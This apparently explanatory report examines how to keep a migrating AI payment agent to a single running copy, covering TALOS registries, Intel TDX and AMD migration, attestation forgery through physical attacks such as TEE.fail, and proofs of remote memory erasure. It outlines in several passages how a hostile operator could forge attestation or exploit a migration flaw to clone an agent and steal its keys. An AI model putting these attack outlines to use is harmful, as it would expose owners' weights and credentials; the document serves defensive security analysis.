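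Beyond ordinary attestation, TALOS gives evidence that the program loaded its state and behaved as expected while doing so, which would reveal whether B had started the right program with damaged state. Over 1,000 runs for each type of application, Vasileaidis and colleagues report that a move takes about 550 milliseconds, not counting network delays, but the three phases in their breakdown take 259, 462 and 86 milliseconds, a total of 807. Either time is short compared with the time needed to send the weights. The researchers also ported the monitoring to Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors, where it slowed the most demanding test program by 1.57 percent.

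The registries are less convincing because each one covers only a single machine, where it allows one active enclave per measurement. Suppose A sends the agent to B, B starts it, and the operator discards B's proof. A can't complete the comparison, so it abandons the move. If A then resumes the original, the agent runs on A and B. If A instead accepts a request from C, C finds no entry for the agent in its own registry and starts it, so the agent runs on B and C. Every machine follows the rule in both cases, but n machines that each allow one instance can run up to n instances between them.

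Only A's registry could prevent the second export, by marking the agent as gone as soon as its state leaves A. A failed start on B would then leave no instance. A would also have to protect the registry against rollback, or A's operator could restore a version in which the agent is still active.

Vasileaidis and colleagues also require a "migration token" for every restart. A token would help if it worked only once and every possible destination could check whether it had been used. But the published steps include only a nonce, which A chooses anew for each attempt, and no shared record of its use. The formal analysis has the same gap. In its cloning test, an attacker wins by running the program on a machine the orchestrator hasn't approved or by forging a certificate, but not by running the same agent on two approved machines. A separate test covers several copies on one destination, but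 not single copies on two different destinations.

A majority-run registry would prevent B and C from both starting the agent. Each would have to claim the agent in the registry first, and only one claim could succeed. Moves would then depend on more than the two machines involved, which TALOS was designed to avoid. The registry would also need a separate name for each agent. TALOS identifies an enclave by its measurement, which is the same for two customers who run the same agent software, so they could not both use one machine.

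### How Intel moves a whole virtual machine

TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, which Intel calls *trust domains*. Intel's TDX module is software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, between the trust domain and the hypervisor. Since version 1.5, the module has supported *live migration*, in which a trust domain keeps running on A while most of its memory moves to B.

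In Intel's specification for this feature (2025), a *migration domain* determines where a trust domain may go. The migration domain is itself a small trust domain, and one runs on each machine. The hypervisor has to link the agent's trust domain to a migration domain before completing the agent's launch measurement. The migration domain therefore appears in the agent's attestation report, and the owner or the bank can refuse an agent whose migration domain they don't recognise.

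The move goes through these stages:

1. The migration domains on A and B attest to each other and check the move against a policy, which can set a minimum software version for B.
2. They exchange *session keys*. The TDX module on each machine generates a key for the data it will send, and the migration domain on the other machine installs that key for decryption. The hypervisors carry the encrypted data but never get the keys.
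3. A's module exports the memory page by page while the agent keeps working. If the agent changes a page that has already gone, A has to send it again.
4. A's module pauses the agent and exports the processor's state and the pages that changed last.
5. A's module issues a *start token*. Without it, B's module won't let the agent run.
6. B's hypervisor commits the move, and the agent runs on B. Any pages still on A can follow in any order.

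Stage 3 takes most of the time, and the agent is still available during it. A 10-gigabit link can copy a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory in about 13 seconds. If 200 MB of changes are left at the end, copying them during the pause takes about 0.16 seconds more. Intel aims for a pause short enough that network connections survive it. In a *cold* migration, the agent is off throughout, and its connections will usually break.

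In stage 3, a hostile hypervisor could deliver an old version of a page after a newer one, which would roll back part of the agent's memory. To prevent this, Intel divides the export into *epochs*, and each page can move only once in an epoch. A's module marks the boundary between epochs with an *epoch token*, and B's module uses these tokens to ensure that later versions of a page replace earlier ones. The start token is the epoch token that ends this ordered part of the move. Order no longer matters after it because the agent on A can no longer change any page.

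A start token can exist only if A's module has already paused the agent. B therefore doesn't need to check that A has stopped, and A can stop without confirmation from B. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a Google review by Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), states that the module must allow only one instance of the migrating machine to run at a time. It also states that availability isn't a security aim of TDX. Intel accepts that sometimes no instance will run, as with a registry that grants leases.

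### Returning to the source after a failed move

Sometimes B fails halfway through a move, and the owner wants the agent to continue on A. Intel's draft of the specification's next version (2026) has separate procedures for abandoning a move in the ordered phase and in the phase after it. They are separate because B can't run the agent until A's module has issued the start token. Before then, A's module can safely resume the agent without an answer from B.

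Once A's module has sent the token, the agent may be running on B, so A's module needs an *abort token* before it can let the agent resume. Intel lists this token among the protocol's messages. B's module creates it when it gives up the import, and won't run that copy afterward. A's module checks the abort token and then lets the agent resume. Alder and colleagues' protocol lacks a signed refusal of this kind. The abort token also makes it safe to try a second destination, because A has to settle the first attempt before it can begin another.

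If the network loses the abort token, B's hypervisor can send it again. If B's machine is destroyed before it can produce the token, the agent on A stays paused permanently, and the owner has to start from a backup. After the commit, any pages still on A exist only there, so if the link fails, the agent on B stops as soon as it needs one of them. An owner can avoid this risk by having the hypervisor send every page before the commit, but this makes the pause longer.

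Intel's rule covers two continuations of one running machine. It doesn't prevent the operator from starting a fresh trust domain on A from the same disk image, so the key service still has to refuse a second request for the disk key. Both machines have to be switched on during a move, and the specification doesn't support saving an image and loading it later. This restriction is sensible here because somebody could load a stored image any number of times.

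Intel designed live migration so that the software inside the trust domain, here the payment agent, takes no part in the move and isn't notified of it. The payment key moves to B with the rest of the memory. The owner should replace the key after a handover, and has to instruct the agent separately to do so. The module moves the virtual machine's memory and processor state, but not the 140 GB of weights in the GPU. B has to load those itself before the agent can resume, so the pause for an agent that runs its own model would be longer than the short one Intel aims for.

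### What Google's review found

Google's engineers worked with Intel to examine version 1.5 of the TDX module in the second and third quarters of 2025. They had the source code and, unlike in their review of version 1.0, a computer to test it on. They read the module's interface by hand, concentrating on what had changed, and wrote a toolkit for testing attacks. Automated code checkers found little. They also used Google's Gemini model to look for flaws.

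They confirmed five vulnerabilities. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and a severity score out of 10.

| Vulnerability | Score | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Take complete control of a trust domain during a move |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Read up to 8 KB of the module's own memory |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Infer parts of the module's memory from inside a trust domain |
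| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Infer parts of the module's memory from the hypervisor |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Infer parts of the module's memory from the hypervisor |

CVE-2025-30513 defeats the purpose of the protocol. A hostile operator of B could have the arriving trust domain treated as if it were being debugged, which gives the hypervisor access to everything in it, including the session key for incoming data. With that key the operator could decrypt and alter the agent's entire state. Swidowski and colleagues describe two ways to continue the attack. The operator could build another trust domain from the decrypted state and destroy the one that arrived, or could cancel the move, let the agent continue on A, and use the credentials taken from its memory.

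In the payment example, the operator of B would then have the agent's memories and payment key, while the owner still saw one healthy agent on A. All three guarantees would fail. The start token would work correctly but would not prevent this, because it controls which machine the module will run, and the operator would no longer need the module's permission.

The attack needs only one machine. A hostile hypervisor on A could begin a move from A to A, never finish it, and read the agent's memory while the agent kept working. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the flaw using one computer as both source and destination. The flaw affects only trust domains whose owner has set them up to be movable.

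Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor, and distributed the updates between September and December 2025, before the public announcement on 10 February 2026. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against customers of its confidential virtual machines. After the announcement, Intel was to begin a process that lets anyone checking an attestation report see whether a machine has the update.

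Updating machine A doesn't protect an agent that moves to an outdated machine B. Swidowski and colleagues therefore advise customers to check that their migration policy sets a high enough minimum version, and to keep migration switched off until the fix is fully in place. There is a good case for leaving migration off permanently if the agent has a payment key. The owner can instead stop the agent on A, start it on B and give it a new key, though this interrupts the agent for longer.

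Another drawback of live migration is the amount of code it adds. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module, though some of them support a separate feature that lets a trust domain run its own virtual machines. About 8,000 lines define processor settings and the tables that migration needs. Alder and colleagues' two components came to 1,157 lines, but they move only a key and some counters and leave the running memory to other software. Microsoft reviewed version 1.5 with Intel and found several vulnerabilities, and Google later found five more. Google also listed 11 lesser bugs and suggested improvements, which Intel doesn't class as vulnerabilities and may address in later versions.

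Google's team did not review the migration domain, because it wasn't considered ready. This omission is serious for anyone who relies on the single-instance rule, because the migration domain handles the session keys. A faulty one on A could give the same key to two destinations, and a faulty one on B could install the same key in two trust domains. Either mistake could let two instances import the same state and the same start token. The module can't detect this, since each import looks correct by itself. The review also excluded attacks that infer secrets from a trust domain's pattern of memory accesses, and a program that checks the machine's configuration at start-up, whose source code Intel didn't provide.

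### AMD's migration agent and portable agent workspaces

AMD's confidential virtual machines can move with the help of a *migration agent* (not an AI agent). Like Intel's migration domain, it is a confidential virtual machine on the same computer, controls where the virtual machine it serves may move, and appears in that virtual machine's attestation report. One migration agent can serve several virtual machines, but each virtual machine can have only one migration agent. An owner can forbid migration agents in the policy that AMD's hardware enforces from launch.

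AMD leaves more of the protocol to the migration agent than Intel does. This gives cloud companies more freedom in arranging a move, but the owner has to look for the single-instance rule in the agent's code. That code should stop the old machine before the new one can start, and it should refuse a second destination until the first has aborted the move.

Both companies' methods move a virtual machine between computers with the same kind of processor. MVVM, a research system for AI agents, moves an agent's running program and working state between devices with different kinds of processor. It runs the agent in WebAssembly, a portable program format, so an agent can begin a task on a phone and continue it on a server. MVVM can also use TEEs to protect the agent from the machine it runs on.

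MVVM uses the same mechanism to maintain replicas in case the network fails, and to run work ahead of time so that an answer is ready sooner. It was not designed to keep an agent to one instance. An owner could use it to move the payment agent from A to B, but would have to add a registry that each copy checks before it starts, and keep the payment key out of the saved workspace.

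## When attestation can be forged

The key service that releases the weights and the bank that accepts B's new payment key each receive an attestation report over the network and check the signatures on it. Neither examines B's hardware, so an attacker who has the keys behind those signatures can pass off any computer as B.

### From the chip's secret to the verifier

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, set out the chain for Intel's confidential virtual machines. In outline, it works like this:

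1. The processor contains a secret. An Intel enclave on the machine derives a *certification key* from this secret and the current firmware version.
2. Intel issues a certificate that ties the certification key to that one chip.
3. A second Intel enclave generates an *attestation key*, and the first enclave vouches for it with the certification key.
4. The second enclave signs the report on the agent's virtual machine with the attestation key.
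5. The verifier checks these signatures in reverse order, from the report back to Intel's own root key.

AMD's chain is shorter, because the security processor signs the report itself, with a key that it derives from the chip's secret.

A valid report shows only that someone with a certified key signed it. It is evidence of protected hardware as long as these keys never leave the hardware.

| Link | What the verifier relies on | What an attacker can do if it fails |
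|---|---|---|
| Chip secret | The secret stays inside the processor | Calculate that chip's keys, even for newer firmware |
| Certification or attestation key | Only the maker's protected code signs with it | Sign a report about any code, from any computer |
| Manufacturer's certificate | The maker certifies only genuine chips | Invent any number of chips |
| Verifier | It checks every report properly | Get an instance accepted without a valid report |

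### What one stolen key does to the move from A to B

Suppose B's operator has extracted a certification key from an Intel server, either B or another one. The operator starts an ordinary program on an unprotected computer, and the program generates the temporary key pair. When the key service sends its nonce, the operator writes a report containing the hash of the agent's approved code, the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key. The stolen key makes the signatures on this report valid. The service finds that A has given up its place in the registry, records B as the holder and sends the data key to the ordinary program.

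The operator can now decrypt the 140 GB of weights and start as many instances as there are machines to run them. The ordinary program also generates the payment key that should have stayed in protected hardware. The bank accepts only one public key, but the operator can copy the matching private key into every instance. All three guarantees fail, and the registry, the key service and the bank have the same records as they would after an honest move.

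The registry still limits when this can happen. While A holds its lease, the key service refuses other applicants, so someone with a stolen key has to wait for a handover or for A to fail. Once the service releases the data key, the registry cannot limit the number of copies.

If a key service accepts every genuine Intel processor, its security depends on all of them. Someone who extracts a key from a second-hand server can use it to forge an attestation, however well the owner guards A.

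### Three physical attacks published in 2025

Three attacks by university researchers made this a practical concern. Each requires a device between a server's memory and its processor, so the attacker has to reach the motherboard. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says its device costs under 50 euros. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, needs less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Researchers from the same universities then extended the work to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), also for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

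| Attack | Access needed | Processors affected | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The motherboard | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap | The motherboard | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | The motherboard and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel certification keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

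B's operator controls the operating system, so the kernel requirement that Schneier (2025) mentions in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* is no obstacle. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an author at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. Any of these times would fit into a maintenance visit.

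Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for SGX or TDX without using either. The Ritual author describes a test in which WireTap's developers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private. The network sent them its secret seed, much as the key service in the example sends out the data key.

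Nvidia's confidential mode depends on the processor for its attestation, so the attack on Intel's reports also undermined Nvidia's. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model application that passed Nvidia's checks. B's operator could likewise present a report from a genuine H100 and load the agent's weights on an unprotected one.

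The researchers extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. If A were such a machine, its operator could take the payment key from the running agent without a forged report or a handover.

### The makers' reply

Intel assigned no CVE number in response to Battering RAM and WireTap, and pointed to a 2021 document stating that its server memory encryption offers only limited protection against physical attackers. Intel's 2025 security notice, *TEE.fail*, maintains that position. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also places attacks like Battering RAM outside the threat model, and AMD plans no mitigation. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm this boundary of the threat model.

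The reply is accurate, but it concedes the case that matters here, because an owner who worries that B's operator will make copies is worried about someone with physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks. Many of these networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location, so that users don't have to trust the operator.

New firmware won't fix this weakness on existing processors. Chuang and colleagues blame a form of memory encryption that Intel adopted on servers so that protected memory could grow from 512 MB to 1 TB, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption with a microcode update. Intel recommends an integrity mode on some recent Xeons as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but not against attacks that only read memory, such as WireTap.

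It is less clear how likely such an attack is inside a large data centre. KU Leuven suggests maintenance staff or a government as possible attackers and warns that the attack leaves no trace. The Ritual author argues that an attacker would have to get the equipment past guards and fit it to a live server, and that colleagues would probably notice. Both can be right, because people may see an attack that leaves nothing in the logs, although in a small company's server room there may be nobody to see it.

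### A software attack on AMD's first generation

Forging attestation doesn't always require physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of an AMD EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone.

AMD designed its attestation keys to recover from a break-in. Firmware versions have numbers from 0 to 255. In simplified form, let s(255) be the chip's root secret and

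s(v − 1) = H( s(v) ),

where H is a hash function. Firmware of version v receives s(v) and derives its attestation key from it. It can calculate the values for older versions by hashing again, but it can't calculate those for newer versions, because nobody can run the hash backwards. If an attacker breaks version 10, AMD can release version 11, and a verifier that insists on version 11 is safe again. An attacker who has s(255), however, can produce valid reports for every version.

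The attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, and B's operator has both. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is hard to accept because the version numbers are meant to stop a flaw in old firmware from endangering reports about new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that they fail to do this on Milan. Until AMD changes its position, a key service that has to enforce a single instance should refuse Milan processors.

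### Secrets that leak from a genuine machine

A protected program can leak data even when its attestation is genuine. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published an attack called TDXRay. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), they claim that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by observing resources that the two share, such as the processor's cache. This is a *side channel*, in which a program's behaviour reveals data that the program never outputs.

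Intel replies that the software inside can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidelines, because the attack relies on memory accesses that depend on secrets. This is realistic for the payment code, which is small and can use libraries written with such attacks in mind, but much harder for the software around a language model. A tokenizer, for example, looks up pieces of text in a table, so its memory accesses naturally depend on the text.

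The size of the secret also matters. A side channel that reveals a few bytes a second would leak a 32-byte payment key within a minute, but would take centuries to leak 140 GB of weights. Side channels therefore threaten single authority and the privacy of the agent's conversations much more than they threaten the claim that no other copy of the weights exists. Good signing code offers little protection against a physical attacker. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a library that already used a method intended to resist timing attacks.

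### The cloud provider's place in the chain

*SoK* found that all the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some also intervene in attestation. A provider that runs the verifier could approve a second instance of the agent without attacking any chip.

The Ritual author compares three providers. On Microsoft's Azure, the hardware measures a Microsoft layer beneath the customer's system, and Microsoft vouches for the rest through its own certificates. AWS's Nitro Enclaves rely on a single chain of signatures that leads to AWS, and they lack the encrypted memory of Intel's and AMD's designs. Google uses Intel's standard attestation for its TDX machines, but when the author wrote, nothing in an attestation report showed that the machine belonged to Google. Anyone with suitable hardware could boot Google's published firmware at home and get an identical-looking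 report.

A government can also compel a provider to help. The author's example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that comes with a gag order. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. A provider under such an order might capture data entering or leaving the protected machine, and the owner would never learn of the copy. The author also suspects that chipmakers keep the root keys of their processors and could be made to hand them over, but calls this speculative.

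### Evidence of where the machine stands

If an attacker might have physical access to the hardware, the key service can ask for evidence that B is in a guarded data centre. Rezabek and colleagues combine the chipmaker's report with one from a *TPM*, a security chip that records what a computer loaded when it started. A cloud provider can also supply a TPM in software. The provider certifies the TPM's key, and the verifier checks that measurements in the two reports match. This stops an attacker from pairing a report from a machine at home with a location certificate from a real data centre.

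Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. This assumption is sensible for a large provider hosting one agent among millions of customers' programs. But it requires the owner to place some trust in the host, which protected hardware was supposed to make unnecessary, and it doesn't help if B is on the premises of the operator the owner distrusts. Even an honest data centre will run two instances if a customer orders two, so the owner still needs the registry.

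Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, objects that a TPM has its own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign a report. The paper also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members verify where a machine is, partly by visiting it, and enter its chip number in a shared register after a majority vote. This takes more work but doesn't require trusting a single company.

### Lists of known chips

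Sakurai's own method is simpler. Every processor with one of the main TEEs has a unique identifier. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each machine it controls, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches a certificate. In the prototype, this added about 5 milliseconds to a check.

The method works even against forged reports, because the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from. The agent's owner could list only A and B, which would make a key stolen from any other server useless. This is the most effective of the replies in this example, because only two chips have to be secure instead of all of Intel's. It fails if B's operator attacks B, so Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the listed machines.

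A list also helps when no key has leaked. An attacker on the network can divert a connection from one genuine instance to another with the same measurement. Sakurai considers this harmless unless the second machine is open to physical attack, but it matters to an owner who wants only one instance, because the bank could end up dealing with a genuine clone. Checking the chip's identifier reveals a clone on another machine, but not one on the same chip.

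Intel and AMD have related schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign the identifiers of its Intel machines. AMD offers cloud providers an attestation key that identifies the provider instead of the individual chip. This key can show who runs a machine, but it can't restrict the agent to B.

### Revoking a chip after its key has leaked

A manufacturer can revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only after somebody discovers and reports the compromise. Sakurai points out that an organisation with its own list can withdraw a machine sooner. Intel's scheme also allows recovery. According to Ritual, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so forged reports under the old one no longer match a current endorsement.

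Revoking a chip protects only future handovers. If the key service releases the data key on Monday and the manufacturer revokes the chip on Friday, the operator still has the decrypted weights. Firmware updates work well against software faults such as CVE-2025-30513, a migration flaw that Intel fixed. But a verifier can't stop TEE.fail by requiring the latest firmware, because the attack succeeded on a machine with the highest rating.

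### Demanding attestations from several makers

An attacker who can forge Intel's reports may not be able to forge AMD's or Nvidia's. But asking B for both a processor report and a GPU report adds little, since the GPU report may come from another computer. Using several machines with processors from different vendors can help, but only if none of them has the whole secret.

Suppose each of three machines has a 5 percent chance of losing its secrets, independently of the others. If each has a full copy of the payment key, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

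1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

If all three must take part in every signature and none ever has the whole key, an attacker has to break all of them, and the chance falls to

0.05³ ≈ 0.01 percent.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same point in general terms. Adding operators makes a wrong result easier to detect, but each additional holder of a secret is another place it can leak from.

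The second figure is too optimistic if one operator runs all three machines, because TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD processors. The machines should therefore have different operators as well as different makers. The weights are harder to protect this way. Several machines can run a model jointly without any of them having access to all its weights, but the extra computation and network traffic would make a 70-billion-parameter model very slow.

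### Capping the loss from a copied key

The owner can also assume that the payment key will leak one day and limit how much can be spent with it. The bank or a smart contract has to enforce this limit, because an operator who can forge an attestation can run the agent with any limit in its own code removed.

If the bank allows the key to spend M a day and cancels it after D days, the loss is at most

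M × D,

however many instances have the key. With a limit of €1,000 and a theft that the owner discovers after ten days, that is €10,000. Ten services with separate limits of €1,000 would raise it to €100,000, so the owner has to add up the limits across all of the agent's accounts. At €1,000 a day, an attacker could recover the cost of the TEE.fail equipment within a day or so and then use it on another server. The owner can make the attack less profitable by also allowing payments only to approved suppliers, with a person approving each new one.

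This requires no trust in hardware, and the bank doesn't need to know that an attack has happened. But it applies only to money. The operator keeps the weights and the agent's memories, and the copies can still send emails and make promises in the owner's name wherever a service accepts the copied credentials.

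## Proving that a remote memory has been erased

After the agent has moved to B, A may still have the 140 GB of weights or the compressed 35 GB version. A's operator can promise to delete them, and A's software can report the deletion, but an operator who wants to keep the model can make the software report anything. A signed statement from protected hardware would be better evidence if A's operator couldn't forge it.

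A *proof of secure erasure* relies on a memory's fixed size, and needs neither promises nor secret keys inside A. If A can show that its memory is full of data the owner has just chosen, it has no room left for the model. In these protocols, the owner's computer is the *verifier* and A is the *prover*.

Researchers developed the method to remove malicious software from sensors and other cheap devices before installing new code. Erasing here means overwriting the old data so that A's own programs can't read it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from deletion that also prevents a forensic laboratory from recovering the data, which requires other methods.

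### Filling the memory with random data

Perito and Tsudik published the first such protocol in 2010. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe how it works. Applied to A, the steps are:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as A has writable memory and sends them to A.
2. A stores them, overwriting whatever was there.
3. A takes the last bits it received as a key and uses them to compute an HMAC, here a keyed checksum, of all the data.
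4. The verifier computes the same checksum and compares it with A's answer.

The data have to be random because A could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved. Suppose A has n bits of memory and secretly reserves y of them. The remaining n − y bits can be in only 2^(n−y) different states, but the verifier could have sent any of 2^n sequences. The chance that A can still reproduce the one it received is therefore at most

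2^(n−y) / 2^n = 2^(−y).

If A holds back just 100 bits, this is already less than one in 10³⁰.

The key comes last because a program computes a checksum by reading the data from start to finish and updating a short running value. If A had the key at the beginning, it could update this value as each piece of data arrived, discard the piece and keep the model. HMAC mixes in the key before the data, so A can't start until the key arrives in the last bits, and by then it must have stored all the earlier ones.

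Perito and Tsudik argued informally that the protocol is secure, but did not specify what properties the checksum must have. The verifier also has to send as much data as A can store, which is slow for a sensor with a weak radio link.

### Generating the data from a short seed

In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs replaced the long message with a short random number, or *seed*. The prover uses the seed to calculate data that fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few items and expects quick answers. The obvious way to cheat is to store only the seed and the model, and calculate each item on request. The protocol therefore has to make the items slow to calculate without the stored data.

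It does so with a graph, a set of points (*nodes*) connected by arrows that never form a loop. The prover calculates a label for each node:

label(v) = h( v, labels of all nodes with an arrow into v ),

where h is a hash function that depends on the seed. To calculate one label, the prover first needs the labels that lead to it.

Researchers analyse such graphs using a pebble game. A pebble on a node means that the node's label is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node only if every node with an arrow into it already has one, but may remove and reuse any pebble at any time. The number of pebbles corresponds to memory, and the number of moves to computing time. On a chain of a million nodes, two pebbles are enough to reach the end, but it takes a million moves. In a well-designed graph, a player who is short of pebbles needs a great many moves to reach some of the nodes, so a prover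 that is short of memory will answer some questions late.

According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, the computing time of the 2011 protocol grows with the square of the memory size. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias presented a protocol whose computing time grows only slightly faster than the memory size, but it is proven to erase only 1/32 of the memory. On a server with 2,000 GB, the proof would cover 62.5 GB, and the rest could hold 55 copies of the compressed model.

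### When another machine supplies the answers

All these protocols assume that the prover has no outside help. If A can reach a second machine with plenty of memory, it can forward the seed and the questions, return the second machine's answers and keep the model. The traditional remedy is to isolate the prover, for instance by putting it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals or by jamming nearby devices. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands.

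He proposed a time limit instead. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must come from nearby. In his model, a protocol exists if the helper must stay some minimum distance from the verifier, however small, but none works if the helper can be right next to it. Bursuc and colleagues later found a weakness in his protocol. Each question ruled out some later ones, so a prover could discard the data it no longer needed and free up memory during the test.

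Their own protocols begin by filling the memory, either with random data from the verifier or with labels from a graph. The verifier then runs a series of timed rounds. In each round, it picks a block of memory at random, and the prover has to return the block's contents within a time limit. An honest prover only has to look them up. The helper may send the prover anything before and between rounds, but is too far away to help during a round. The verifier chooses each block independently of the earlier ones, so the prover can't discard anything as the test goes on.

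For the graph version, let the memory consist of m blocks of w bits, let the attacker use at most M bits of it for the test, and let r be the number of rounds. Bursuc and colleagues require a graph in which a missing label takes at least γ hash calculations, where γ is more than the number q that the prover can perform within the time limit. The chance of passing without erasing the rest of the memory is then at most

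(M′ / m)^r + 2^(−w₀).

The values of M′ and w₀ depend on the attacker. If the attacker calculates only hashes that belong to the graph and never guesses an answer, w₀ = w and M′ is M / w, rounded up. M′ / m is then simply the share of memory used for the test. The paper's example is a device with 100 KB of memory that may be hiding 6 KB of malicious software. It can use 94 percent of its memory for the test, and

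0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.001,

so 112 rounds reduce its chance of passing to one in a thousand.

For attackers without these restrictions, w₀ = w − log₂ m − log₂ q, and M′ is M / w₀, rounded up, which makes the bound weaker. The version with random data doesn't need this distinction, because its proof doesn't depend on hash functions or on how fast the attacker can calculate.

In either version, the verifier needs some other way to know which device it is testing, such as looking at it. The erasing program also takes up some memory, which it can't overwrite. To keep this unerased part small, Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph whose labels can be computed with hardly any working space beyond the memory they finally fill.

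### Tests on microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the small chips that run household and industrial devices. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier and communicated with the chips by Bluetooth. The protocols by Bursuc and colleagues were set to 71 rounds, enough to guarantee, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, that 90 percent of the memory is erased. The times below are totals in seconds, measured with the fastest hash function for each protocol and chip.

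| Protocol | Share erased | Resists a distant helper | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | All | No | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
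| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | 90% | Yes | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | 90% | Yes | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best on every chip. Sending the data was quick on the first two chips, which used a simple Bluetooth module, and slow on the third, whose newer version of Bluetooth added more overhead to each message. The 2011 protocol did well despite its quadratic computing time because the memories were small. The hash function also mattered a lot. On the CC2652, the 2011 protocol took 1.9 seconds with SHA-256, which the chip has a built-in circuit for, and 31.7 seconds with Ascon, a function designed for small devices.

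Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend the random-data version by Bursuc and colleagues when the memory is large, the network is fast and security matters. An AI server fits this description, but its memory is about 250 million times the 8 KB they erased. Even on the microcontrollers, they overwrote only a fixed area of memory, because a larger area might have overlapped memory that the program was using. On the F5529, the fastest hash function took up about 23 KB, more than ten times the area it helped to erase.

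### A server with 2,000 GB

Suppose A has 2,000 GB of writable memory, counting working memory, GPU memory and disks, and the owner wants evidence that A hasn't kept the 35 GB model. A can keep it only by leaving at least 35 GB untouched, so the verifier has to establish that A has overwritten more than 1,965 GB. Sending that much random data over a 10-gigabit link takes

1,965 × 8 / 10 = 1,572 seconds,

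or about 26 minutes.

The verifier then checks blocks at random. The model takes up 1.75 percent of the memory, so A passes r rounds with a probability of about

(1 − 0.0175)^r.

This probability falls below one in a thousand after 392 rounds, and below one in a million after 783. The proven bound for random data is slightly weaker. With 32-byte blocks, it requires 505 rounds to reach one in a thousand, which takes half a second at a millisecond per round. The 71 rounds used in the microcontroller tests would not be enough, because a server that has erased only 90 percent of its memory still has 200 GB free, more than the uncompressed model needs.

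Sending a seed would avoid the 26-minute transfer, but the guarantee is weaker. If labels are 32 bytes long and A can calculate 40,000 hashes within the time limit, the formula for unrestricted attackers gives a bound above 100 percent on their chance of success, which rules out nothing. With 512-byte labels, the same formula gives a bound of one in a thousand after about 1,140 rounds. The 112 rounds in the paper's example apply only to attackers who never guess.

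No version can show that A has erased its 32-byte payment key, because the erasing program alone needs far more memory than that. The owner has to make the bank reject the old key instead. The agent's memories may also be small enough to survive undetected, especially if they are mostly text.

### Trials on AI hardware

*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes the closest thing to a test on an AI server. The company ran the basic protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and erased more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of working memory and an attached disk. On a server with an AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs, it measured how fast the hardware could calculate the labels. It then scaled these results up to a GB200, a newer Nvidia system that it did not test. It has not yet published calculations for the timed rounds on such hardware.

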